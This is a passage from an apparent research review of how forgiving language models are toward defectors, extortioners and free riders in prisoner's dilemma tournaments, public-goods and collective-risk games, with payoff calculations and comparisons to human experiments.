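Those who think the experiments reveal a disposition can reply that careful design removes some of the noise. Fontana and colleagues, for example, tested comprehension, ran long games and used no personas. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, told their models to look for exploitable patterns, and Han and colleagues told theirs to be cooperative or selfish. Neither of these two studies reports a comprehension test.

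Longer games reduce random error. If a player cooperates at random half the time, its measured cooperation rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points over ten rounds and about 5 over 100 rounds. Comprehension checks would also help with results like Qwen's, where the model may have confused the two options.

But neither remedy removes an effect of the wording, because every repetition uses the same words. The gap between GPT-5.2's prose and bullet-list results was already far too large to be chance, with a 95% interval from 62 to 88 points. Misunderstanding is also an unlikely cause, since the rules and payoffs were the same in both conditions. Longer games can also add problems. For example, Llama 2 went back to cooperating with a constant defector once its record of the game grew long.

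Ye and colleagues consider the related objection that all empirical methods are sensitive to detail. They agree, but point out that other fields routinely deal with this, for example by repeating an analysis under many reasonable choices. For forgiveness, this would mean measuring the rate under several wordings and reporting the range. Staying below the bound under every wording would be much better evidence of a model's firmness than a low average.

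### Whether an opponent could use the sensitivity

An opponent can exploit an agent's sensitivity to wording only if the opponent controls some of the wording. The company that deploys an agent normally writes the agent's persona and decides how to store its history. An opponent has more influence over units and language, since it can quote a price in cents or in thousands and choose the language of a negotiation.

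The results for Grok suggest how much this could matter. In the game used by Han and colleagues, a partner who always defects receives an average penalty of 6(1 − c) if the model cooperates in a share c of rounds. Mutual cooperation gives a penalty of 2, so a constant defector does better than under mutual cooperation when c is above 2/3. At Grok's lowest cooperation rate, the defector's penalty would be about 4.4 a round, and at its highest about 0.5. These figures assume that Grok would cooperate as often with a defector as it did with a copy of itself. That is doubtful, because a copy that cooperates gives Grok nothing to retaliate against.

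Unpredictability could also deter an exploiter who does not know how a particular agent will respond, although the exploiter can often test the agent while losing few points. With the usual payoffs, a partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation loses only 1 point against tit-for-tat, and gains 2 points if the agent forgives. Against grim trigger, the partner loses at least 2 points in every remaining round. A partner who repeats the test from time to time could therefore discover that an update or an edited prompt has made an agent more forgiving, possibly before the company that runs the agent notices.

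## Whether exploitative opponents earn more against language models

Whether an exploiter profits depends on the points it scores, which few experiments report for each opponent. A model's cooperation rate does not show this. Evidence on periodic defectors is especially scarce. Two tournaments had language models play large sets of programmed strategies. One included an alternator and the other probably did, but neither reports what the alternator scored against any model.

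### An alternator in an evolutionary tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of five phases each. Six began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. In each phase, every player faced all the others, and copies of high-scoring strategies replaced copies of low-scoring ones in the next phase. The games used the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs and had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. The prompt included this probability and the goal of maximizing total score. Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the rest used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

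Alternator, one of the classic strategies, cooperates in the first round and then alternates between defecting and cooperating. It died out in the three of these tournaments that had a 10% chance of ending, but kept both its copies in the two that had a 25% chance.

This is weak evidence about the models, because only 4 of the 23 opponents that each Alternator faced in the first phase were language models, so how it did depended mostly on the other programs. Its survival in the 25% tournaments is weak evidence too. Under the reproduction rule, a strategy with two copies normally keeps both unless its score falls more than about 13% below the average, so Alternator could have done noticeably worse than most and still survived.

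Payne and Alloui-Cros publish head-to-head scores for Gemini against win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger, but not against Alternator. They released the move-by-move records, so other researchers could calculate the missing scores.

They also quote Gemini's explanation for one move against Alternator. Gemini listed the opponent's moves so far as C, D, C, D, C, D, C, predicted a defection next, and added that defecting would be the better choice even if the prediction was wrong. By then Gemini had defected five times in a row. If it cooperated in the first two rounds, it had 20 points after seven rounds and Alternator had 10. Mutual cooperation would have given each 21.

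Another quoted explanation comes from an OpenAI model playing against Prober, which opens with C, D, C to test its opponent. If the opponent tolerates the defection, Prober switches to tit-for-tat, so a tolerant player loses points to it only once. If the opponent retaliates, Prober defects for the rest of the game. By the model's count, after ten rounds it had cooperated six times and Prober had defected eight times. Whatever the order of the moves, these counts give Prober between 30 and 32 points and the model between 10 and 12. Prober earned at least as much as it would have from ten rounds of mutual cooperation, because the model cooperated in at least half of the rounds in which Prober defected. The model then decided to defect. This is a single unfinished match, but it shows that a persistent defector could earn as much against a model of that generation as it would have from mutual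 cooperation.

### What the models' responses would earn a defector

Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how often the newer models cooperated after each outcome, and the next table gives the rate after CD. In the tournament with "added random players", they kept returning a player that moves at random to the population. The final tournament had four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a Bayesian program, which estimates its opponent's strategy and picks the best reply.

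| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 3.4% | |
| 25% chance of ending | 18.5% | 1.7% | |
| 75% chance of ending | 16.7% | 0% | |
| 10%, added random players | 23.4% | 11.0% | |
| 10%, three language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

These figures and the rates after the other three outcomes together imply what a partner would earn per round in a long game if each model reacted only to the last round.

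| Model and tournament | Partner always defects | Partner alternates | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 1.32 | 1.12 | 2.89 |
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 1.38 | 1.49 | 2.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three models | 1.57 | 1.24 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o mini, three models | 1.94 | 2.09 | 2.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, three models | 3.06 | 3.08 | 2.94 |

A defector would earn more than a cooperator only against Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and the gain is little more than a tenth of a point per round. In the same tournament, GPT-4o mini forgave almost half the time after it cooperated and its opponent defected (CD). But it seldom returned to cooperation after mutual defection, so a defector would still earn about a point less per round than a cooperator. A high forgiveness rate after CD is therefore not enough to make defection more profitable if the model is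 slow to resume cooperating after mutual defection.

These are estimates, and the rates behind them average over very different opponents. A model that often forgives a random player might treat a strict alternator differently once it detects the pattern. The results also don't carry over to later models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated after CD when Pal and colleagues asked it.

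Claude 3 Haiku's tolerance did not hurt it in the tournament. It went from four copies to five, while GPT-4o mini fell to three. Gemini and the Bayesian program did best, with six each. No program in the field defected on a schedule or in every round, and the random player had only one copy left by the second phase, so a forgiving model was at little risk of exploitation.

### Cooperative models in a hostile population

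In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had died out by the third phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and finished with 16 of the 24 places. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that being cooperative was catastrophic for OpenAI's models in hostile environments.

That may be right about cooperativeness, but the result isn't evidence of excess forgiveness. Games in this tournament lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so most ended before a player could forgive or punish a defection. When GPT-4o mini did get another move after being exploited, it usually retaliated. It lost because it opened with cooperation in games too short for it to benefit from cooperating.

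The results of two classic strategies support this. Suspicious tit-for-tat differs from tit-for-tat only in that it opens with a defection. Tit-for-tat died out in the same phase as GPT-4o mini, while suspicious tit-for-tat took the eight places that Gemini did not.

No OpenAI or Google model died out in the longer games. According to the paper's text, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined in the 25% tournament, but the population table shows two copies in every phase. Claude 3 Haiku played only in the final tournament, so the results don't show how it would have done among hostile players. The researchers ran each tournament once, so small differences in the final numbers are hard to interpret.

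### How people respond to extortion

Extortioners provide better evidence on points earned because researchers have tested the same ones on people and on language models. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) describes the standard experiment, in which sixty biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know that it was a program or how long the game would last.

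Two of the four programs were extortioners, with extortion factors of 3 (strong) and 1.5 (mild). The other two were generous, meaning they never end up ahead of the other player in the long run. Against all four, the student earned the most by cooperating in every round. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, gives the payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, so one of the usual points was worth ten cents.

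| Program | Program's average score | Its long-run score if the student always cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| Mild extortion | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| Mild generosity | 2.35 | 3.00 |
| Strong generosity | 2.37 | 3.00 |

The extortioners outscored the students they played but earned less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated with the extortioners in 34.2% of rounds and with the generous programs in 67.7%. Students also learned to cooperate more with the generous programs, going from 53% of the first ten rounds to 76% of the last ten. Their cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30% to 40%, which could be chance.

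This resistance cost the students money. Those who faced the strong extortioner earned about 1.28 points a round, whereas full cooperation would have earned them 1.91. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that cooperating 10 percentage points less often lowered a student's earnings by 0.11 points a round and the extortioner's by 0.29. They interpret the resistance as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions. But simple reciprocity would produce much the same behavior. Across all four programs, students cooperated in 81% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22% after it had defected.

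People resist extortion less when they have enough time to learn and no human opponent to resent. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* repeated the experiment with the strong versions of both programs and 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew that they were playing a computer. The extortioner did better than the generous program only when the students knew and the game lasted 500 rounds. In that condition, it averaged 2.94 points, against 2.26 for the generous program. Students' cooperation with it rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred, as many found that cooperating earned them the most points.

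### Five small models against the same programs

Jung and colleagues used the same four programs to test five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. Unlike the students, the models were given the exact length of the game, and their prompt instructed them to maximize their total score.

The first column of figures in the next table is each player's cooperation rate with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortioners, a measure of how well it distinguished between them. The second shows how much its cooperation dropped after exploitation.

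| Player | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B (instruction-tuned) | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned) | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Students in the 2014 experiment | +0.34 | not reported |

DeepSeek's model distinguished between the programs about as well as the students did, and Qwen3-8B did so more sharply. Llama 3.1 8B instead cooperated more with extortioners than with generous partners, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

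Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively and can be exploited, whereas reasoning models weigh immediate payoffs too heavily. The division is not so clean, since Olmo, a reasoning model, hardly distinguished between the programs, and Gemma did slightly better.

The paper shows the scores only as a plot. Under extortion, the reasoning models' games cluster near mutual defection, where both sides earn about 1 point a round, and the instruction-tuned models' games are more spread out. The paper notes that the opponent is ahead more often against the instruction-tuned models. But an extortioner comes out ahead whatever the other player does, so its lead is weak evidence about the model. A model that ends up near mutual defection has reduced its own score as well as its opponent's.

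### Whether compliance with an extortioner is a failure

The strong extortioner defects in the first round and always defects after the other player defects. It cooperates 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after defecting against a cooperating player. Over 30 rounds, a player who always defects against it therefore gets 30 points. A player who always cooperates gets about 55 on average, while the extortioner gets about 113.

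Knowing when the game ends makes almost no difference. Defecting in round 30 is worth about 1.6 extra points because the program has no chance to respond. Defecting in round 29 as well would guarantee that the program defects in round 30, which loses more points than the extra defection gains.

A model that worked all this out would cooperate with all four programs until the last round. It would score about 0 on both of Jung and colleagues' measures, the same as a model that cooperates whatever its opponent does. Qwen3-8B, which looks best on these measures, lost points by refusing to cooperate with the extortioners. The measures show whether a model reciprocates, but reciprocating does not earn the most points in these games.

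This does not explain Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, because it was not following the best reply either. A drop of −0.28 means that its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation was 28 percentage points below its rate after being exploited. Since no rate can exceed 100%, Llama must have defected at least 28% of the time after mutual cooperation. Defecting then lowers its total score against all four programs. Against the strong generous program, for instance, a defection wins 2 extra points, but the program then cooperates only 18% of the time in the next round. Llama's behaviour is closer to not tracking the opponent at all than to "compliance".

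The stronger defence of Jung and colleagues' reading is that a deployed agent doesn't know whether its opponent's rule is fixed. If an extortioner can learn, refusing to cooperate may persuade it to ask for less. But people do not always give in to this pressure. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played both roles, and in two of the three conditions players could win a €10 bonus for being competitive. Those who played like extortioners faced frequent retaliation and earned less from the game itself than generous players. They still did not become more cooperative towards partners who cooperated, and the bonus more than made up for their losses. An exploiter with a reason outside the game to come out ahead may be just as hard to discipline.

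Llama's forgiveness would also be a mistake against a periodic defector, which defects on schedule whether or not Llama cooperates. But the experiment can't show how much a periodic defector would earn from Llama. Llama's cooperation rate after being exploited must be at least 28%, so it could be above or below the generosity bound of 1/3.

### The tournament against 240 strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* entered language models, which it does not name, in a tournament with 240 programmed strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds, with the length known in advance, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Each pairing played 20 times. The strategies probably include periodic defectors, since the similar collection Knight and colleagues used had an alternator, but the paper does not give the models' scores against individual strategies of this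 kind.

The paper instead reports that the models steadily accumulated wins. This is some evidence against excess forgiveness, because a player can outscore an opponent only by exploiting that opponent more often than the opponent exploits it. The exploiter gets 5 points and the exploited player gets 0, so each extra exploitation widens the gap by five points. Neither a player who always cooperates nor one who plays tit-for-tat can ever win a match, so the models must have exploited many opponents. They could still have lost heavily to a few skilled exploiters, and the paper says that wins came more slowly against adaptive strategies.

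In a second experiment, the opponent changed its strategy mid-game. The paper contradicts itself about whether models or people adjusted sooner. The introduction says people adjusted 24.5 rounds sooner than the models. The results section says people were slower, and its table lists 3.7 rounds for the best model and 5.4 for people. A lead of 24.5 rounds is impossible if the model needed only 3.7, so the reported measurements favour the models.

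Those measurements deserve little weight, however, because only ten people took part and two figures in the same table conflict. The table lists an average payoff of 4.25 for a model that cooperated in 81.4% of its moves after the switch. With the stated payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points a round, so the two figures cannot describe the same rounds on the same scale.

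The paper's definition of adjustment also doesn't suit the question of exploitation. It counts the rounds a player takes to "recover" after the opponent's switch, so a model that forgave a persistent defector sooner would count as adjusting faster. When the opponent went from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% at once and then slowly climbed back. The paper describes this as finding a balanced response, but if the opponent kept defecting, returning to cooperation was the wrong adjustment, similar to what Llama 2 did when it could see the whole history.

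### Recognizing a defector and acting on it

A model can lose points to an exploiter because it misjudges the opponent or because it judges correctly and cooperates anyway. In Gemini's match with Alternator, ordinary retaliation protected Gemini before it recognized the pattern. Its five defections began in round 3, right after Alternator's first defection, when there was no pattern to see yet. Recognizing the pattern later gave it a reason not to go back to cooperating.

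The explanations collected by Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that thinking about the opponent mattered more for OpenAI's models than for Gemini. In a sample of explanations that followed a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when they discussed the opponent's strategy or behaviour and never when they did not. Gemini retaliated 97% of the time when it discussed the opponent and 85% when it did not. The OpenAI figure for explanations that did not discuss the opponent is based on only about 23 cases, and other language models decided which explanations counted as discussing the opponent. A model already inclined to retaliate may also write more about what its opponent has done.

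*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a study led by Chaipat Tirapongprasert, examined the link more directly. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 50 games against each of five fixed opponents. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt gave only a 70% chance of another round and showed the last ten rounds. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, about which of the five types the opponent was and about the next move. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

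The table shows how often the model identified the opponent correctly and the average probability it gave to the best move, before any reasoning and after all of it.

| Opponent | Correct type, before | Correct type, after | Best move, before | Best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
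| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The first row shows that the model often recognized a defector without acting on it. Before reasoning, it identified a constant defector 91% of the time but gave only a 34% probability to defecting. Reasoning hardly changed the identification but raised the probability of defecting to 94%. This could help explain why some models that answer without long reasoning tolerate obvious defectors. The evidence is only suggestive, because a reasoning model forced to answer at once may behave differently from a model trained to answer that way.

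The model rarely identified a random opponent, but it defected when unsure, which was the best move anyway. These figures imply that the model cooperated about 13% of the time, so a random opponent would average less than 1 point a round. An alternator cooperates as often as a random opponent and would earn about the same if the model treated it the same way.

Defecting when unsure works badly against tit-for-tat, and reasoning made the model's choices against it worse. After several rounds of mutual defection, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector. In 95% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. By the last ten rounds, it gave defection a probability of 73%. The model forgave too little here, since tit-for-tat would have gone back to cooperating after a single cooperative move.

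Das and Dube did not include a periodic defector among the opponents or the possible answers. Mistaking one for a player who always cooperates would do no harm, since the best reply to both is to defect, but a model that took it for a well-meaning partner who occasionally errs would wrongly forgive it. If an opponent defects every tenth round, a ten-round history contains exactly one defection, which looks the same whether it was accidental or scheduled. Only a longer record could show that the defections come at regular intervals.

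## Forgiving free riders in public-goods games

In a public-goods game, each of N players receives e tokens and decides how many to pay into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m, a number larger than 1 but smaller than N, and all players share the result equally, whatever they paid in. A player who contributes c tokens therefore earns

e − c + m × (total contributions)/N.

In a game with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens, but the group receives 1.6. The table shows one round in which each player contributes everything or nothing.

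| Number of contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | | 20 |

A lone free rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than it would by contributing, and the other three earn 24 instead of 32.

Forgiveness works differently in public-goods games because retaliating against a free rider also hurts cooperators. Withholding cooperation in a two-player game hurts only the other player, but a player who stops contributing to a group reduces the payoffs of the free rider and every cooperator by 8 tokens each.

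Suppose a player free rides once and then goes back to contributing. It gains 12 tokens by free riding, then loses 8 in the next round for each player who retaliates by contributing nothing. If only one player retaliates, the free rider is still 4 tokens ahead, so one retaliator cannot protect the group alone. A second retaliator would put the free rider 4 tokens behind, but the two would also cut the remaining cooperator's earnings from 32 to 16, which may provoke that player to stop contributing as well.

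Targeted punishment avoids this. If players can pay one token to take three from someone else, five tokens are enough to turn the free rider's gain of 12 into a loss. This costs the three cooperators less than two tokens each on average and doesn't harm bystanders, although each cooperator would prefer the other two to pay.

Tolerating a free rider also hurts cooperators less than in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating with a constant defector earns nothing. Three cooperators with one free rider still earn 24 tokens each, more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. With two free riders, the remaining contributors earn only 16 each.

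### Sanctions among copies of one model

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would pay to sanction one another. They adapted a 2006 experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of the two groups, and it then shared a pot only with that group's members.

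Members of the group with sanctions then saw what each of the others had contributed and received 20 more tokens to spend or keep. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Agents in the group without sanctions kept the extra 20. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed. The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

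| Player | Tokens contributed | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or fewer | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% in final rounds | 1.66 | near 0% in final rounds | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
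| o3-mini, high | 12.57 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.28 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

The last five rows are OpenAI reasoning models, including o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from one run, and the figures for the other models come from five.

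Llama 3.3 contributed slightly more than people did, with almost no punishment. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that models may not understand deterrence and may simply favour positive interactions.

Free riding was common only among some of the reasoning models, in line with what Tewolde and colleagues found for newer ones. One o1-mini agent explained that the others had been contributing about 10 tokens, so giving nothing would maximize its own payoff. It was exploiting cooperators rather than retaliating. But reasoning did not always lead to free riding, since o3-mini at medium effort always contributed more than 5 tokens.

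### Whether reluctance to punish is forgiveness

In the groups of Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, no agent ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so a low ratio of punishments to rewards is not evidence that the agents forgave free riders. There were smaller shortfalls to punish, especially among GPT-4o agents, who contributed 15 or more tokens only 53% of the time. The experiment also could not have measured forgiveness of repeat offenders, because it gave the agents new labels every round. An agent could punish a low contribution it had just seen but could not tell whether the same player had also contributed little in earlier rounds.

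The payoffs show how much the agents punished each other. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, the one paid and the three taken. Without punishment, agents who contribute an average of c tokens earn an average of 40 + 0.6c. Llama 3.3's agents would have earned 51.2 by this formula but earned 46.8, so they must have bought an average of about one punishment token each per round. GPT-4o's agents earned 48.1, almost the same as the 48.2 expected without punishment, so they hardly punished at all.

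GPT-4o therefore earned the most of any model despite contributing five tokens fewer than Llama 3.3. Its reluctance to punish did not visibly reduce its agents' earnings. In Llama 3.3's groups, punishment used up more than a third of what the agents gained by contributing, and it probably wasn't needed to keep contributions up. In a single additional run where a punishment took only one token instead of three, Llama 3.3 still contributed 18.8 tokens.

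Withholding rewards from a free rider can also partly substitute for retaliation. If Llama 3.3's agents each bought about one punishment token a round, a ratio of 0.06 implies that they each spent about 18 tokens on rewards. In a group of seven, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything, so losing 18 tokens in rewards would more than cancel the gain. No free rider appeared, so it is unknown whether Llama 3.3's agents would have withheld rewards from one.

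Leniency is harder to judge in the groups with many free riders. The o1-preview agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer about half the time and used only 0.08 punishments per reward, but they spent more than half their time in the group without sanctions, where no agent could punish another.

Other experiments suggest that models are willing to punish but do not always punish the right players. *Outraged AI* (2025) gave models a 60-trial game in which an outside observer can pay to punish an unfair division between two other players, and argues that models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), the option to punish did little to increase cooperation in groups of Qwen 2.5 models, which punished contributors. Free riders could still profit in such a group even if its members punished often.

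### Conditional cooperation and decline

Even without sanctions, players can respond to free riding by contributing less. Many people adjust their contributions in proportion to what others give, a pattern called conditional cooperation. Researchers measure it by telling a player the others' average contribution and asking how much the player would give. A typical conditional cooperator gives 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token in the average.

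Human groups usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less as the game goes on. If everyone gives 60% of what the others gave in the last round, contributions fall steadily even when nobody intends to free ride. A few committed free riders speed up the decline.

Teo compared this pattern with the play of Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The game was the one in the opening example, played for ten rounds. In the human data, from 96 people in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the models keep to a fixed level of play and do not update it during the game.

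Rising contributions alone do not show that the models tolerated free riders. Copies of one model with the same settings tend to contribute similar amounts, and a conditional cooperator surrounded by steady contributors has no reason to cut back. Contributions in human groups decline partly because the members differ. The answers to Teo's direct question about the others' average contribution are better evidence, and they show that the larger models do respond to that average.

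These slopes make it possible to estimate what a free rider would earn. Suppose three players contribute all 20 tokens when the others do, and give b tokens less for every token by which the others' average falls short. Beside a fourth player who never contributes, each of them settles at

c = 20(1 − b)/(1 − 2b/3)

tokens, and the free rider earns 20 + 1.2c. This is more than the 32 tokens from full cooperation whenever b is below 0.75. Because the three players respond in proportion, the schedule doesn't matter in a long game. Free riding every fourth round pays if constant free riding does.

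| Player | Slope b | Constant free rider's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.12 to 0.23 | 41.8 to 43.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 to 0.34 | 40.5 to 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.47 to 0.70 | 33.5 to 38.5 |
| Human conditional cooperators | 0.5 to 0.7 | 33.5 to 38.0 |

By this estimate, the models and people all forgive too much, and the largest model is about as forgiving as people are. The estimate overstates what a free rider can gain, because it assumes that the group would otherwise contribute everything. Human groups rarely do that without sanctions, and as their contributions decline, a free rider has less to take. The estimate also assumes that the models would act in a game the way they answered the question.

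Contributions did decline in groups of other models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (December 2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large play ten rounds, with the length announced. Each agent either contributed 10 tokens or kept them. The multiplier was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, and the prompts, in English or Vietnamese, gave the agents a cooperative or selfish persona. Contributions started at roughly 40% to 60% and fell over the game, faster in Vietnamese. They were higher when the multiplier was larger, as expected, because an agent loses 6.3 tokens by contributing at a multiplier of 1.1 and only 0.3 at 2.9.

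This resembles the human pattern but could have a different cause. Agents that knew the last round was coming had a reason to stop contributing whatever the others did. Huynh and colleagues think contributions may have fallen more steeply in Vietnamese because agents reacted to early free riding, but they did not control what any agent's partners did. The personas also had a large effect. Agents told to be selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time.

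The agents with a cooperative persona came closer to showing forgiveness. Some of them kept contributing while others in the same group free rode, even late in the game, and this pattern was most persistent with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiment does not give a forgiveness rate because it measured how often the three agents' choices differed, not what each agent did after others free rode.

### One model among five free riders

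To test whether models cut back when others free ride, researchers have to control how the other players behave. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) did this with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps their remaining units. Otherwise, everyone loses them with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 a round.

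In one part of the study, a model played with five programs that never contributed. One player can give at most 40 units, so the group was certain to fail, but the model had to discover this from its partners' moves. A model that gives 2 units a round can be sure of failure after the sixth round. The pool then holds 12 units, and even if all six players gave the maximum from then on, they would add only 96, too little to reach the target.

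The table compares contributions in these games, before and after the target became unreachable, with those in groups of six copies.

| Model | Among copies | Among free riders, before the outcome was settled | Among free riders, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
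| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna lowered their contributions well before the outcome was settled, as conditional cooperators would. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed its usual share until further contributions became pointless, then stopped. Grok 4.20 gave somewhat less than usual, but still about 31 of its 40 units. Qwen3-235B gave about 30 units, far more than it gave among copies of itself.

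Some models respond to free riders and others do not, even among models available in the same year. The amounts that Qwen and Grok paid after the outcome was settled are hard to justify, whatever they believed about their partners. Arithmetic errors may partly explain these payments, since the prompt listed every contribution but not the total. The prompt also said that the group "must" reach the target, which could have encouraged a model to make up the missing money.

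This generosity didn't help the free riders, who had the same chance of keeping their 40 units whether or not the model contributed. Qwen and Grok wasted their own units, but nobody exploited them. An ordinary public-goods game has no target, so every token a model contributed would raise the free riders' earnings, and contributing as steadily there would make free riding profitable.

### Evidence from mixed groups

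Huynh and colleagues had Gemini and Qwen3-235B agents play a collective-risk game together, and Qwen usually free rode by contributing 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round. When the group needed exactly one more round of equal shares to reach the target, Qwen withheld its final contribution 92% of the time. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games.

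Even so, Qwen came out ahead of its partners, because players in the same group face the same risk and whoever pays less keeps more. The other agents had no chance to forgive or retaliate because the game was over. A player who withheld payments in rounds 3 and 6 would have tested their forgiveness, but the study had no such player.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) gives clearer evidence of one model taking advantage of another. The study put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into mixed groups of five for ten rounds. The agents publicly announced their intentions before each move but did not have to keep to them. In the public-goods game, the average payoffs of models in the same group differed by up to 0.45 points a round. The differences were larger in the diner's dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive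 meal.

A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round in that game, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap persisted through all ten rounds. Shi and colleagues attribute it to how the agents responded to announcements. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, while the Claude agents ordered the expensive meal regardless of what Llama announced.

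Llama would have earned about 2 points a round if it had also ordered the expensive meal, so it lost points by cooperating. But the Claude agents also did worse than they would have under full cooperation, which gives every player 3 points. Llama's tolerance therefore does not meet the two-player definition of excess forgiveness, because one tolerant player cannot make defection more profitable than cooperation for four defectors. A game with one defector and four tolerant players is a more serious test.

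Other studies have included uncooperative agents in different ways. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) used agents inclined to defect persistently, and cooperation was lower with them in all five rounds, but the game was a two-player prisoner's dilemma rather than a group game. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) used a diner's dilemma for groups and prompted some agents to defect until punished. Prompts also set the other agents' strategies, so the results compare strategies and do not show how forgiving a model is without instructions. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) also concerns uncooperative behaviour in groups of language models.

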